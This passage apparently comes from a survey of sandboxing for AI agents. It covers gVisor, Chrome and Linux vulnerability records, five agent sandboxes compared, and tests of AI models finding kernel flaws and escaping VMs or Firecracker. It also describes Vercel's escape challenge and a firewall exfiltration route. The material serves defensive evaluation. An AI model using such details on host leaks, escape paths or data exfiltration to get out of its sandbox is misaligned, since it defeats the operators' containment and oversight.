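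Cost was a large part of the decision to use gVisor instead of microVMs. According to Tan and colleagues, microVMs have to run on bare-metal hosts, meaning physical servers with no other hypervisor underneath. gVisor can run inside ordinary rented cloud virtual machines, which they found much cheaper. It also works with the tools Tencent already used to manage containers. They mention its good reputation for isolation but did not test gVisor against attacks.

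Their main worry was gVisor's incomplete imitation of Linux. They ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections of programming tasks, both in gVisor and in an ordinary container, and counted how many passed. Three of the ten collections appear separately here:

| Collection | Cases | Ordinary container | gVisor before repairs | gVisor after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |
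| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% |

Before the repairs, gVisor passed about 1,200 fewer cases than the ordinary container. Most of the failures came from a few software projects, so one correction could fix hundreds of cases. Such failures matter for training because a model could be penalized for a correct solution that the sandbox failed to run.

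The ordinary container failed about 13% of the cases because some tests were unreliable, some lacked software they needed, and Tencent had not finished adapting its own system to Multi-SWE-RL. Without running the ordinary container for comparison, engineers could easily have blamed gVisor for all of these failures. gVisor's final lead of 0.13 percentage points means very little because of the unreliable tests. One of them, for instance, failed about a third of the time in any environment, depending on the order in which the tests ran.

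Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing ordinary containers with gVisor barely reduces correctness. That seems right for these tasks, but they had used failures from the same tests to repair gVisor, so a new set of projects would probably reveal more gaps. After the repairs, two of the 89 Terminal-Bench cases still failed in gVisor, and none failed in the ordinary container.

Some problems caused no test failures. Engineers noticed that processors were unusually busy and traced this to tmux, a program that manages terminal windows. It was using 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container because gVisor's version of one system call changed a value that Linux leaves unchanged. After the fix, tmux's processor use fell to zero.

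A bug in a build tool caused another failure that had looked like a gVisor bug. The tool sometimes deleted a folder while another part of the tool was still writing to it. The same command also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container, and gVisor's slower system calls only made the conflict more likely. Tan and colleagues don't give an overall figure for this slowdown, so their results show that programs still work in gVisor but not how much longer they take.

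Tencent's engineers could not examine so many differences by hand. They had AI coding agents read the logs and source code, sort thousands of cases by cause and suggest repairs, which the engineers then reviewed. gVisor's developers have accepted more than ten of the fixes. If the AI is untrusted, this review becomes part of the security boundary, because an AI is helping to change the software that confines other AIs. Even a repair made in good faith enlarges the attack surface if it adds system calls.

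### Why compartments are still uncommon

Tencent put a ready-made boundary around whole programs. Dividing a single program into compartments is harder, and few developers do it. To find out why, Lefeuvre and colleagues narrowed down 9,083 papers from leading conferences between 2003 and 2023, added work from other sources, and compared this research with mainstream systems.

Research systems and mainstream systems had little in common. Researchers had developed automatic tools and new kinds of boundaries, while mainstream systems mostly relied on manual division and older, heavier mechanisms. For example, researchers have long recommended keeping cryptographic keys in a separate compartment, but the leading cryptography libraries still have no workable way to do it.

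Lefeuvre and colleagues think this is partly because most researchers solve only one part of the problem. A developer has to decide on a policy, express it in the program and enforce it while the program runs. A fast enforcement mechanism is of little use to a company that can't work out which parts to separate, and a tool that suggests good boundaries doesn't help if using them means rewriting the program.

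Automation can't fully replace a developer's judgment, because a tool can detect which data each part of a program uses but not whether it should use that data. Suppose an invoice program's decoder reads the company's bank password because of a careless design. A tool that grants whatever access the code already uses would preserve that access, while someone who understands the program would remove it. The developer can help the tool by marking the password as confidential, but only if they know about the problem.

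Smaller compartments make these decisions harder. They can follow least privilege more closely and contain some flaws that larger compartments can't. But they also put boundaries between internal functions whose authors never expected hostile input, so programmers have more places to check and more chances to create a confused deputy. The number of possible one-way connections also grows quickly, from six among three compartments to 380 among twenty. A default rule can deny most of these, but someone has to choose the exceptions correctly.

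How compartments exchange data is another compromise. If they send messages, the receiver gets its own copy to check, but copying takes time and older programs may need substantial rewriting. If they share memory, existing code needs fewer changes, but one compartment may alter the data after the other has checked it. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that developers of newer tools for dividing existing programs had moved towards shared memory, accepting somewhat weaker security. AI agents may be easier to divide using messages, because many already send their tools written requests and wait for a reply.

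Separating components also creates new kinds of failure. Under Site Isolation, one frame can crash while the rest of the page keeps running, which most users would prefer to losing the whole page. But if the broker for an invoice agent crashes after sending a payment and before recording it, simply restarting it could pay the supplier twice. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that deployed systems often need to keep running when a part fails, but very few of the research designs provide for this.

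## Vulnerability records: how often boundaries fail and how fast they are repaired

Chrome's engineers spent five years on Site Isolation, which was worthwhile only if the boundary holds. One way to check is to count its known failures. Software makers publish notices when they fix security flaws, and most flaws get an entry in a public catalogue called CVE. Chrome's record is unusually full because many people attack the browser and Google pays outsiders who report flaws.

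### Chrome flaws that attackers found first

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone finds it or an attacker uses it. In 2025 Google fixed eight Chrome zero-days that attackers were already using, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). The 2026 total had also reached eight by 10 November, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (2026).

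| Part of Chrome with the flaw | 2025 | 2026, to 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| V8, which runs scripts | 4 | 4 |
| Loading and interpreting pages | 1 | 2 |
| Graphics | 2 | 2 |
| Messages between processes | 1 | 0 |

V8 runs inside the renderer, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it is normally still in the sandbox. At least four of the 2026 flaws were confined this way. Three were in V8 and one was in the code that handles page styles, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026), Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* and Paganini's *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (2026).

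The CVE entries for 2025 describe two flaws as sandbox escapes, one in the message system and one in graphics. Another 2025 flaw let a malicious page obtain data from other websites, crossing the boundary between sites without leaving the sandbox. The two graphics flaws of 2026 are harder to classify. Google released no details of the attacks using the April flaw, but SecurityWeek noted that attackers often use flaws of this type to escape a sandbox or run their own code.

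That makes two acknowledged sandbox escapes among 16 exploited flaws, which is probably an undercount. Site Isolation limits a compromised renderer to little more than its own site's data, so an attacker who uses a valuable V8 flaw most likely has a second flaw for escaping the sandbox. SecurityWeek suspected this was true of the V8 attack that Google stopped in June. If investigators recover only the first half of an attack, only the renderer flaw enters the public record.

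### What Google pays for a way out

Google's bug rewards roughly indicate how much harder it is to escape Chrome's sandbox than to take over a renderer. In spring 2026 Google cut the basic reward for a memory error in Chrome to $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. It still offered up to $250,000 for a full chain, a set of flaws that together take an attacker from a web page to control outside the sandbox. In October it raised the basic reward to $2,000, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026). Certain flaws in the browser, graphics and network processes now earn $4,000, and high-impact flaws earn up to $20,000.

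A full chain can therefore earn 125 times the basic reward, partly because the researcher must find several flaws and show that they work together, and partly because Google wants some kinds of report more than others. The cut in spring followed a flood of reports from people using AI tools, and some rewards fell to a tenth of their earlier level. The researcher who reported the seventh zero-day of 2026 received only $2,500, even though attackers were using it.

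Google left its bounty for a full exploit chain unchanged in spring, which suggests that AI had not yet made complete attacks as common as single flaws. Complete attacks may be getting easier to build, though. Cubbins (2026) reports in *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* that researchers at the security company XBOW built one in six days with an OpenAI model. Many AI agents and their sandboxes stay in use for much longer than that.

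### More searching finds more flaws

In June 2026 Google released Chrome 149 and 150, which together fixed 1,072 security flaws. That was more than the previous 23 major versions had fixed combined, and by late July the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek. Google attributed the surge to AI. Its engineers had built a system that uses Gemini models to search Chrome's code for vulnerabilities.

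Chrome updates continued to include large numbers of security fixes through the autumn. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 353 in Chrome 156, and credits some of the critical ones to a researcher at Anthropic assisted by Claude and to OpenAI's Codex Security. On 2 December, *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) reported another 229 fixes. Google generally reserves the "critical" rating for flaws that could let a web page run code outside the sandbox.

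Chrome's code can't have become that much worse in a few months, so most of these flaws must have been there for some time. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one, a sandbox escape that had survived for more than 13 years. It let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading files on the user's computer, which makes it an example of the confused deputy problem. The flaw was absent from Chrome's public record during those years.

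The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used didn't rise in the same way. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days across all products in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers may need only a few working flaws at a time, so a larger supply wouldn't necessarily lead to more attacks. Investigators may also be able to examine only so many attacks a year, which would limit the count. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

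Code that enforces a boundary can have the same kinds of errors as the code it confines. Chrome 156, for example, fixed a high-severity memory error in the Site Isolation component, and Google paid $10,000 for the report.

The surge makes Chrome's older record less reassuring for AI developers. Most of that record dates from before attackers had such tools, and an AI in a sandbox may be skilled enough to search for flaws from the inside.

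### From the report to the restart

A fix protects users only after it reaches their computers. Google divides the process into five steps: someone finds the flaw, engineers assess it, they fix it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts Chrome.

The time from report to release varies even for flaws under attack. Google learned of the November zero-day on 6 November and had released a fix by the 10th. A researcher at Seoul National University reported the seventh zero-day on 6 August, and the fix came out around 9 September. Google learned in late April of the V8 flaw it fixed in June. These dates don't show how long users were exposed, because nobody has published when the attacks began. Attackers may have used a flaw for months before the report, or discovered it separately while Google was working on the fix.

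Publishing a fix creates a risk for anyone who hasn't installed it, since attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Google therefore often keeps the details private until most users have updated. It is also testing two security releases a week and developing updates that need no restart, according to TweakTown's *Google's AI patched more Chrome bugs in two releases*.

Authorities may soon know more about such attacks than the public does, because EU law requires manufacturers to report them but doesn't make every report public. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*).

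### The Linux kernel

The kernel matters more than any other shared component, because most sandboxes used for AI agents depend on it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel flaws in the two years to May 2026. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Most of the flaws are also in parts of the kernel that a given sandbox can't reach, such as drivers for hardware the computer doesn't have.

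Google's rewards for kernel attacks are more informative, since a researcher has to demonstrate a working attack to get paid. In June 2023 Google reported that it had paid $1.8 million since the program began. Around 60% of the previous year's submissions had exploited flaws in io_uring, a kernel feature that lets a program submit many disk and network requests at once, as had every submission that got past Google's experimental kernel defenses.

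Google removed access to io_uring rather than continuing to fix its flaws one by one. It turned the feature off in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it. This put a whole group of flaws out of attackers' reach, including ones nobody had found yet, though some programs would have run faster with io_uring. The 60% may overstate how weak io_uring was compared with the rest of the kernel, because researchers who see others earning money from one feature have a reason to look there too.

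Few AI agents need io_uring. gVisor's Sentry rejects the system call that sets it up, and operators who run agents in ordinary containers can block that call with a filter.

Contests provide another kind of record. At Pwn2Own, researchers attack up-to-date products in front of judges, and the makers receive the details so they can repair the flaws. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organizers paid $908,750 for 39 zero-days in the first two days of the May contest. On the third day, one researcher gained higher privileges on Red Hat Enterprise Linux and earned $5,000, and a team did the same on Windows 11 for $7,500.

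These prizes are much smaller than Google's $250,000 for a full Chrome chain, but the amounts aren't directly comparable because Pwn2Own pays less for repeat wins, and both of these wins came in later rounds, after other contestants had had a turn at the same product. Still, several teams brought attacks on the same operating systems in the same week. Designers of a sandbox that relies only on the host's kernel should therefore expect a skilled attacker to get through eventually.

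Sometimes contestants bring a flaw that someone else already knows about, which the organizers call a collision. One of the two flaws in another attack on Red Hat Linux was already known, and a team that successfully attacked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used a flaw from an earlier attempt. Collisions mean that an unreported flaw may not stay secret. They also make repairs more valuable, because fixing a flaw that several people can find stops all of them from using it.

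One team failed to get its attack on VMware's ESXi hypervisor working within the time limit, which is only weak evidence that ESXi is secure.

### Which Xen flaws affect Qubes

A separate kernel for each compartment keeps most kernel flaws from reaching the host, but hypervisors and the programs around them have flaws too. Google's ChromeOS, for example, runs some software in virtual machines. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, 2026) lists fixes for two named virtual-machine escapes in November, one rated high severity and the other medium. The same update fixed a flaw that could expose files on the host.

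Qubes depends on Xen, whose developers publish an advisory for each vulnerability. Since 2017 the Qubes developers have kept a public list showing whether each advisory affects their system. They introduced the list in *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* (2017), where they wrote that Qubes had "typically not been affected" by new advisories.

Part of the explanation is the counting method. Qubes OS's *Xen security advisory (XSA) tracker* records only a yes or no for whether a flaw affects the system's security, and a flaw that only lets an attacker crash or freeze the computer gets a "no". A crash is an annoyance for a desktop user, but a company that runs thousands of AI agents on shared servers might lose a day's work for all of them, so it would need to check the "no" entries before adopting the Qubes list.

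Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-01-27* (2026) describes an advisory about a flaw that weakened only the isolation between programs inside one virtual machine. Qubes doesn't rely on that isolation, because it treats each virtual machine, or qube, as a single compartment. The developers planned to include the fix in a later update but didn't issue a security bulletin. A company that put several customers' agents in one virtual machine would have relied on the isolation that the flaw weakened.

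The developers have also reduced the set of Xen functions a qube can call. Early versions of Qubes ran most qubes with paravirtualization, in which the guest kernel calls Xen to manage its memory. After several serious flaws were found in that part of Xen, Qubes 4.0 moved most qubes in 2018 to a method in which the processor does more of this work. Like Google's decision about io_uring, the move protected users against later flaws in the same code.

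When an advisory does affect Qubes, the Qubes developers almost always publish the fix with their bulletin, so a user who installs updates promptly is unlikely to be exposed to anything on the list. But the list leaves out flaws that Xen's developers are keeping secret while they prepare a fix.

### The thin record for pledge

OpenBSD publishes security fixes for each release, but it doesn't tally the flaws that let a program do something its pledge promises should have prevented. Google's bug bounties for Chrome and Linux don't cover pledge, so there is no good basis for comparing how often pledge and seccomp fail.

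OpenBSD's small kernel and cautious developers may well have produced a sound mechanism. But OpenBSD has far fewer users than Linux, and a researcher who finds a way past pledge can expect much less money than for a flaw in Linux or Chrome. The list of known flaws would therefore probably be short whether or not the mechanism is sound.

### Five sandboxes for AI-written code

Products built specifically for AI agents are newer, so their record is short. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined five of them in May 2026, each with its default settings on the same server. They distinguish the product a customer installs from its engine, the component that does the isolating. The flaw counts below are for the engines and cover two years.

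| Product | Engine | System calls the engine's filter allows | Host details leaked, in 28 checks | Published flaws | Flaws that could lead to an escape | Age of engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker (microVM) | 55 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 399 days |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | Not counted | 1 | 2 | 1 | Over 471 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
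| gvisor | gVisor | 84 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Current |
| daytona | runc (container) | No filter | 10 | 4 | 4 | Current |

An attacker who had taken over Firecracker could still make 55 kinds of system call to the host's kernel, and one who had taken over gVisor's Sentry could make 84. The Sentry needs more because it does work that Firecracker leaves to the guest kernel. Docker's standard filter permits 361 unconditionally. Daytona starts its containers in a mode that turns that filter off, and an operator can't turn it back on without changing Daytona's source code.

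The leaks in the table let confined code read facts about the host. In daytona, these included the serial numbers of the server's disks, which could help someone recognize the same machine later. The leaks could also help an attacker choose a suitable attack, or help an AI work out whether it is in a test environment it has seen before, but none of them would let an agent escape.

In another test, the confined code tried 14 kernel functions associated with past attacks. It reached 5 in gvisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and daytona, and 12 in arrakis. Most of the functions reached in the microVMs belong to the guest kernel, so those counts overstate the exposure. Daytona's 11 is more serious than microsandbox's because the functions belong to the host's kernel.

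The escape column includes potential escapes, for which nobody has published a complete attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count leaks of host data separately, though some of these leaks also cross the boundary. They call the two Firecracker flaws of 2026 the engine's first published escape flaws, but their history of the engine lists a potential escape from before 2021. A member of the Qubes security team brought the Cloud Hypervisor flaw to light, and engineers at Meta fixed it.

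All four of runc's flaws could lead to an escape, as could 13 of the 16 in its whole history. This is expected, since there is no second kernel to block an escape. Daytona is also exposed to flaws in the host's kernel, which are not included in the table.

### Fixed by the engine, missing from the product

For Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc, the typical delay between the announcement of a flaw and the release of a fix was zero days. The longest was 26 days, for a runc flaw that had returned after an earlier repair. All three projects use coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the developers and nobody announces it until a fix is ready. This makes the delay close to zero almost by definition, so it shows that the developers handle reports in an orderly way but does not measure how long they took to produce the fix.

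gVisor's developers usually fix a flaw first, and its CVE entry follows later. For four flaws published since 2023, the fix came out between 165 and 458 days before the public entry. Customers who kept up with gVisor's releases already had the repair when they first heard about the problem.

Delays were much longer in the products. The developers of arrakis chose a version of Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025 and were still using it more than 471 days later, after 12 newer releases. The self-hosted version of e2b had used the same Firecracker build for 399 days. Customers of e2b's cloud service can't tell which build they have, because the company doesn't publish it.

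These are the ages of the engine versions, so they overstate how long customers went without a particular security fix. Arrakis had been missing one important fix for about 90 days and another for about a week. e2b had gone 44 days without an available fix for a potential escape. Even 44 days is a long time to leave a published flaw open when the sandboxed code comes from a model that may be able to read and understand the notice.

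Daytona has the weakest type of boundary of the five, but its usual installation included every runc fix from the period. Arrakis has a stronger type but lacked two important fixes. A buyer would miss this difference by comparing only the types of sandbox or only how quickly each engine's developers respond, so the comparison also has to include each product's update policy.

### When the record is empty

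Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank libkrun on this measure, although it is the only engine in the table with no published flaws. Its 72,000 lines of code almost certainly contain some, so either nobody has looked hard enough or the developers have fixed some without announcing them.

The lack of published flaws in libkrun is probably because few people have looked for them. One sign of this is that libkrun has no public fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. gVisor and the Linux kernel both have fuzzers that run continuously and publish their results. Firecracker's public code doesn't include a fuzzer either, though Amazon may run one privately. gVisor has three published flaws, but because it is constantly tested in public, its record is better evidence of security than libkrun's.

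A search can also return nothing because of a fault in the database. The database Andronchik and Lokhmakov had planned to use returned nothing for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor or gVisor, although other databases listed flaws in all three. Totals for past periods can also change. When they repeated their kernel search six weeks later, the number of flaws listed for May 2025 had risen from 28 to 86, because new entries were still being added for old fixes.

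Severity scores also vary between databases. One database rated a Cloud Hypervisor flaw 7.2 out of 10 and another rated it 9.1, because the scores rest on different assumptions about whether an attacker needs access to the machine. A company that installs only "critical" fixes would have patched the flaw only if it relied on the second database.

Attacks that nobody notices are a bigger gap, because no database can record them. Careful attackers remove their traces, and one who has escaped a sandbox may be able to alter the logs outside it. Investigators also tend to look where they expect trouble, such as journalists' phones and government computers. Few routinely examine the servers that run AI agents, so a sandbox maker can truthfully report no known escapes even if nobody has checked for them in years.

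## Controlled tests: attacks on interfaces, hardware and AI sandboxes

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in vulnerability records by running their own attacks on compartment boundaries. They have tested the interfaces between compartments, the processors that compartments share and, in 2026, sandboxes for AI agents. In the newest tests, AI models do much of the attacking.

### Bad data from a captured neighbour

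If an attacker takes over a program's image library but can't break out of its compartment, the main program still calls the library and uses the data it returns. In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) tested how much damage that data can do. They built ConfFuzz, a fuzzer that changes data as it passes between two parts of a program and records whether the receiving part crashes.

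ConfFuzz simulated attacks from a captured part of a program in two kinds of scenario. In a sandbox scenario, it attacked the main program from an untrusted library. In a safebox scenario, it attacked a protected part, such as the code that handles secret keys, from the rest of the program. The programs were not divided into compartments during the tests, so the results show what a captured part could do if a developer added a boundary at that point and changed nothing else.

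| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Scenarios without a flaw | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 31 | 3 | 379 |
| Safebox | 8 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 39 | 3 | 629 |

The scenarios covered 36 interfaces in 25 popular applications. The developers of 12 compartmentalization tools had already presented 16 of these scenarios as uses for their tools.

In more than three quarters of the scenarios, at least one flaw could make the victim write to memory incorrectly. Every safebox had at least one flaw that let the attacker read memory at an address of the attacker's choice, which defeats the purpose of a safebox. Earlier projects had isolated the secret keys of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers use, at two places in its code. Lefeuvre and colleagues could extract keys at both, using a single flaw each time. Even perfect memory isolation would not have prevented this, because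 the attacker could make the protected code itself disclose the keys, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

The number of flaws had no correlation with the size of the interface, so letting fewer functions cross the boundary may not reduce them. The Apache web server's interface for add-on modules has a single function, yet ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there. That function gives the module a record with more than 75 fields, many of which lead to further records about connections and memory. Moving the boundary inwards, around the library that the module uses to do the same job, exposed more functions but reduced the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5.

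One interface with 47 functions had no flaws. The program only sends data to the library, which formats and saves it, and nothing comes back that could do harm. An AI agent can rarely work this way, because people use agents for their answers. A more realistic option is to have the agent return a few simple values, such as an invoice number and an amount, instead of a complicated record that other programs have to interpret.

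Splitting a program without redesigning its interfaces gives less protection than hoped because its functions were written for trusted callers. In a third of the sandbox scenarios, the compromised part crashed more than one component, sometimes because a trusted component had passed bad data on to another. Adding checks afterwards is difficult because the component that receives the data first may lack the information needed to validate it, and the one that has this information may be written as if the data had already been checked. For OpenSSL, the researchers concluded that the key-handling functions would need to keep their own record of where valid keys are, which means redesigning them.

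ConfFuzz also found old flaws in software already in use. One was in sudo, the program that gives Linux users administrator rights. It was about a decade old, and a user could trigger it without taking control of any compartment. Another, which did little damage, was in the Nginx web server, whose developers had separated its processes by hand.

The total of 629 is rough. A crash shows a potential vulnerability, and the researchers developed full attacks for only a few. But ConfFuzz didn't look for leaks of confidential data or for values that change after a check. It also ran each program in a single configuration, so in some scenarios it reached less than a tenth of the interface's functions.

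### Reading memory through the processor

ConfFuzz assumed that the isolation between compartments holds. Experiments on speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions will be needed and runs them early, tested that assumption. In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), a JavaScript program bypassed the browser's restrictions and read data from the memory of the browser process running it. The researchers also crossed the boundary between separate processes, but they did so with native code, which runs directly on the processor and gives an attacker more control than a web script.

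*ret2spec* (2018) reached a similar result through a different part of the processor's prediction hardware. Websites shared memory at the time, so in its threat model a malicious page might read data from the current tab, including frames from other sites, or possibly from every open tab.

Google's engineers attacked their own browser to find out whether software could stop untrusted code from reading secrets in the same process. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019) report that such code could read all the memory in its process, and that they knew of no comprehensive software remedy. On the processors of the time, no programming language could keep a secret from code in the same process. The engineers therefore moved Chrome's security model to separate processes, as Site Isolation does.

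According to *CorbFuzz* (2021), a study of browser security policies, running sites in separate processes makes most leaks between them unexploitable. For attacks that use the processor's cache, it says only that separation reduces the chance of success.

Later experiments support that caution. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) lists a portable attack that worked on both Safari and Chrome, and another that stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox. The most recent browser experiments it cites, from 2025, read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome on computers with Apple's M2 and M3 processors. Those processors predict the data a program will need as well as which instructions come next, and the data predictions, which are newer, created new leaks.

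The Safari results are expected, since Safari doesn't have Site Isolation. The Chrome results don't necessarily mean that Site Isolation failed, because it doesn't stop a script from reading its own process. That process may hold other pages from the same site and any files from other sites that Chrome's filter let through. An experiment shows that Site Isolation failed only if it recovers data that should have been in a different process.

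These are all laboratory attacks on particular chips, so they don't show how often attackers exploit such leaks. They do show that two compartments on one processor share a component that software makers don't control. A browser maker can choose what goes into each process, but only the chip maker can change how the processor guesses. Operators of AI sandboxes should be at least as careful as browser makers, because an agent that writes and compiles its own programs runs native code. Operators can avoid the problem by paying for a separate physical computer to hold a very valuable secret.

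### What CHERI would have stopped

CHERI changes the processor, but its chips are too rare for anyone to have counted the real attacks it prevented. Researchers can instead check which past flaws it would have blocked. In 2020, Microsoft's security engineers reviewed the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019 and estimated that CHERI, together with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of them.

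This was a judgement about past reports, and nobody attacked a CHERI version of the products. Attackers who faced CHERI would concentrate on the remaining third of flaws, so the share of successful attacks it prevented could be smaller than the share of flaws it stopped. When CHERI stops a flaw, the program usually crashes, which protects a password but still helps an attacker who only wants to shut the program down.

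The later ConfFuzz study, by Lefeuvre and colleagues, sorts flaws between compartments into eight classes. CHERI can deal with two of them, false addresses and false sizes or positions, once developers have adapted the program. It also limits the damage from a third, corrupted objects. It does nothing about the other five, which include leaks of confidential data and functions that another compartment calls in the wrong order.

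The two results are compatible, since one is a count of flaws and the other a count of classes, and the classes CHERI handles may contain many of the flaws. But the second result matters more to someone who wants to use CHERI to divide a program, because CHERI stops a compromised library from forging a pointer but leaves the programmer to decide whether to trust what the library returns.

### An AI searches the Linux kernel

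Until recently, skilled people had to find such flaws one at a time. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a single run of an automated system on the Linux kernel. AI agents searched the code for likely flaws, and further stages confirmed which were real, assessed whether an attacker could use them, and wrote patches. The run confirmed 948 flaws that let a program already on the computer gain higher privileges, and it cost $1.2 million in AI usage at list prices.

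Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system reproduced 1,724 flaws in isolated environments before duplicates were set aside, and gives the average cost as $1,279. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, adds that the agents built a working attack for each of the 948 flaws and that OpenAI hasn't released the model.

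A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). That leaves about 630 others, at roughly $1,900 each if the whole $1.2 million is assigned to them. By comparison, the researcher who gained higher privileges on Red Hat Linux at the May 2026 Pwn2Own contest won $5,000. This makes the AI look somewhat cheaper than it was, because the $1.2 million excludes the researchers' time and the expense of training the model. But an attacker needs only one flaw and can stop paying after finding it.

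These flaws matter for AI sandboxes because exploiting them requires running a program on the computer, and an agent in an ordinary container already does that. A seccomp filter, gVisor or a microVM would prevent the agent from reaching some of them.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the flaws as found and fixed, but OpenAI's own summary says that the system "generated patches". The kernel's maintainers still have to review and accept a patch before it can reach users' computers. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly, but an available fix can take a long time to reach a product, as happened with the 399-day-old engine in e2b.

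Progress between models has been abrupt. Anthropic asked its Opus 4.6 model to build working attacks from flaws the model had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, a newer model, succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, and an attack on the engine alone wouldn't escape Firefox's sandbox. Still, a sandbox maker who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the next model.

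A kernel flaw doesn't always defeat the whole sandbox. In 2026, four major Linux privilege flaws became public in about two weeks. Red Hat's *fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back* describes an attack prompted by these disclosures on a container in OpenShift, Red Hat's system for running containers. The attack gained administrator control inside the container almost at once but couldn't reach the host. This is encouraging evidence for several layers of protection, though it comes from one person at the company that sells the product.

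Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model defeated an ordinary virtual machine at three successive patch levels but failed to escape from Firecracker. The first round ended in a crash rather than a clean escape. The test used a single machine with some hardware protections switched off, and the agent started on the host.

### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

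In a larger test of Firecracker in August 2026, the cloud company Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could break the boundary of the sandbox it sells for running AI agents' code. Each customer's code runs in a Firecracker microVM. A firewall on the host, out of the code's reach, controls which outside addresses the code can contact.

The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September. A low-severity report earned between $1,000 and $5,000, and a critical one between $25,000 and $50,000. The $50,000 maximum was reserved for attacks that read or changed another customer's data. Researchers had to demonstrate the attack on a live sandbox. Two reports with the same underlying cause counted as one.

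Vercel defined the boundary unusually precisely. It assumed that the attacker already controlled everything inside the microVM, including its kernel, so escaping the container inside the microVM earned nothing. Reaching the host, reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox, and sending data past the firewall all counted, even if the attacker sent the data without leaving the microVM. Many sandbox tests leave out sending data past the firewall, although an agent could leak a customer database that way without taking over the host.

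Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, reports in *PwnEscape* that the challenge's final tally included one critical finding, a flaw Yibelo had found within three days. It allowed code in a sandbox to read parts of the host's memory, which Vercel confirmed on its live service. On pwn.ai's own computers, which Yibelo had set up to match Vercel's, the flaw could also crash the host or give the attacker full control of it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that no entry in the challenge demonstrated access to a customer's files or secrets, and that there is no sign of a real attack using the flaw.

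The flaw was in the host's Linux kernel, in networking code that many cloud companies share. It was not in Firecracker or in Vercel's configuration, which Yibelo described as hardened beyond the industry standard. The microVM's small size kept its own attack surface small, but its network traffic still had to pass through the host's much larger kernel. Vercel notified other providers, and a Red Hat engineer wrote a fix. The Hacker News calls the fix deliberately partial, since the engineer describes it as an additional layer of defence and notes that a fuller check is possible.

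Yibelo told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning behind this result, while people directed the work and checked its findings on real systems. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had set an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox, and it hadn't escaped. That failure could easily have looked like good evidence that the boundary was secure.

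Six weeks after the challenge closed, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in the firewall (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). An agent could send data to a server the customer had approved, which then passed it on to the attacker's server. Because the sandbox never contacted the attacker's server itself, its records looked normal. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Vercel told AIR's researchers that it needed time to fix it.

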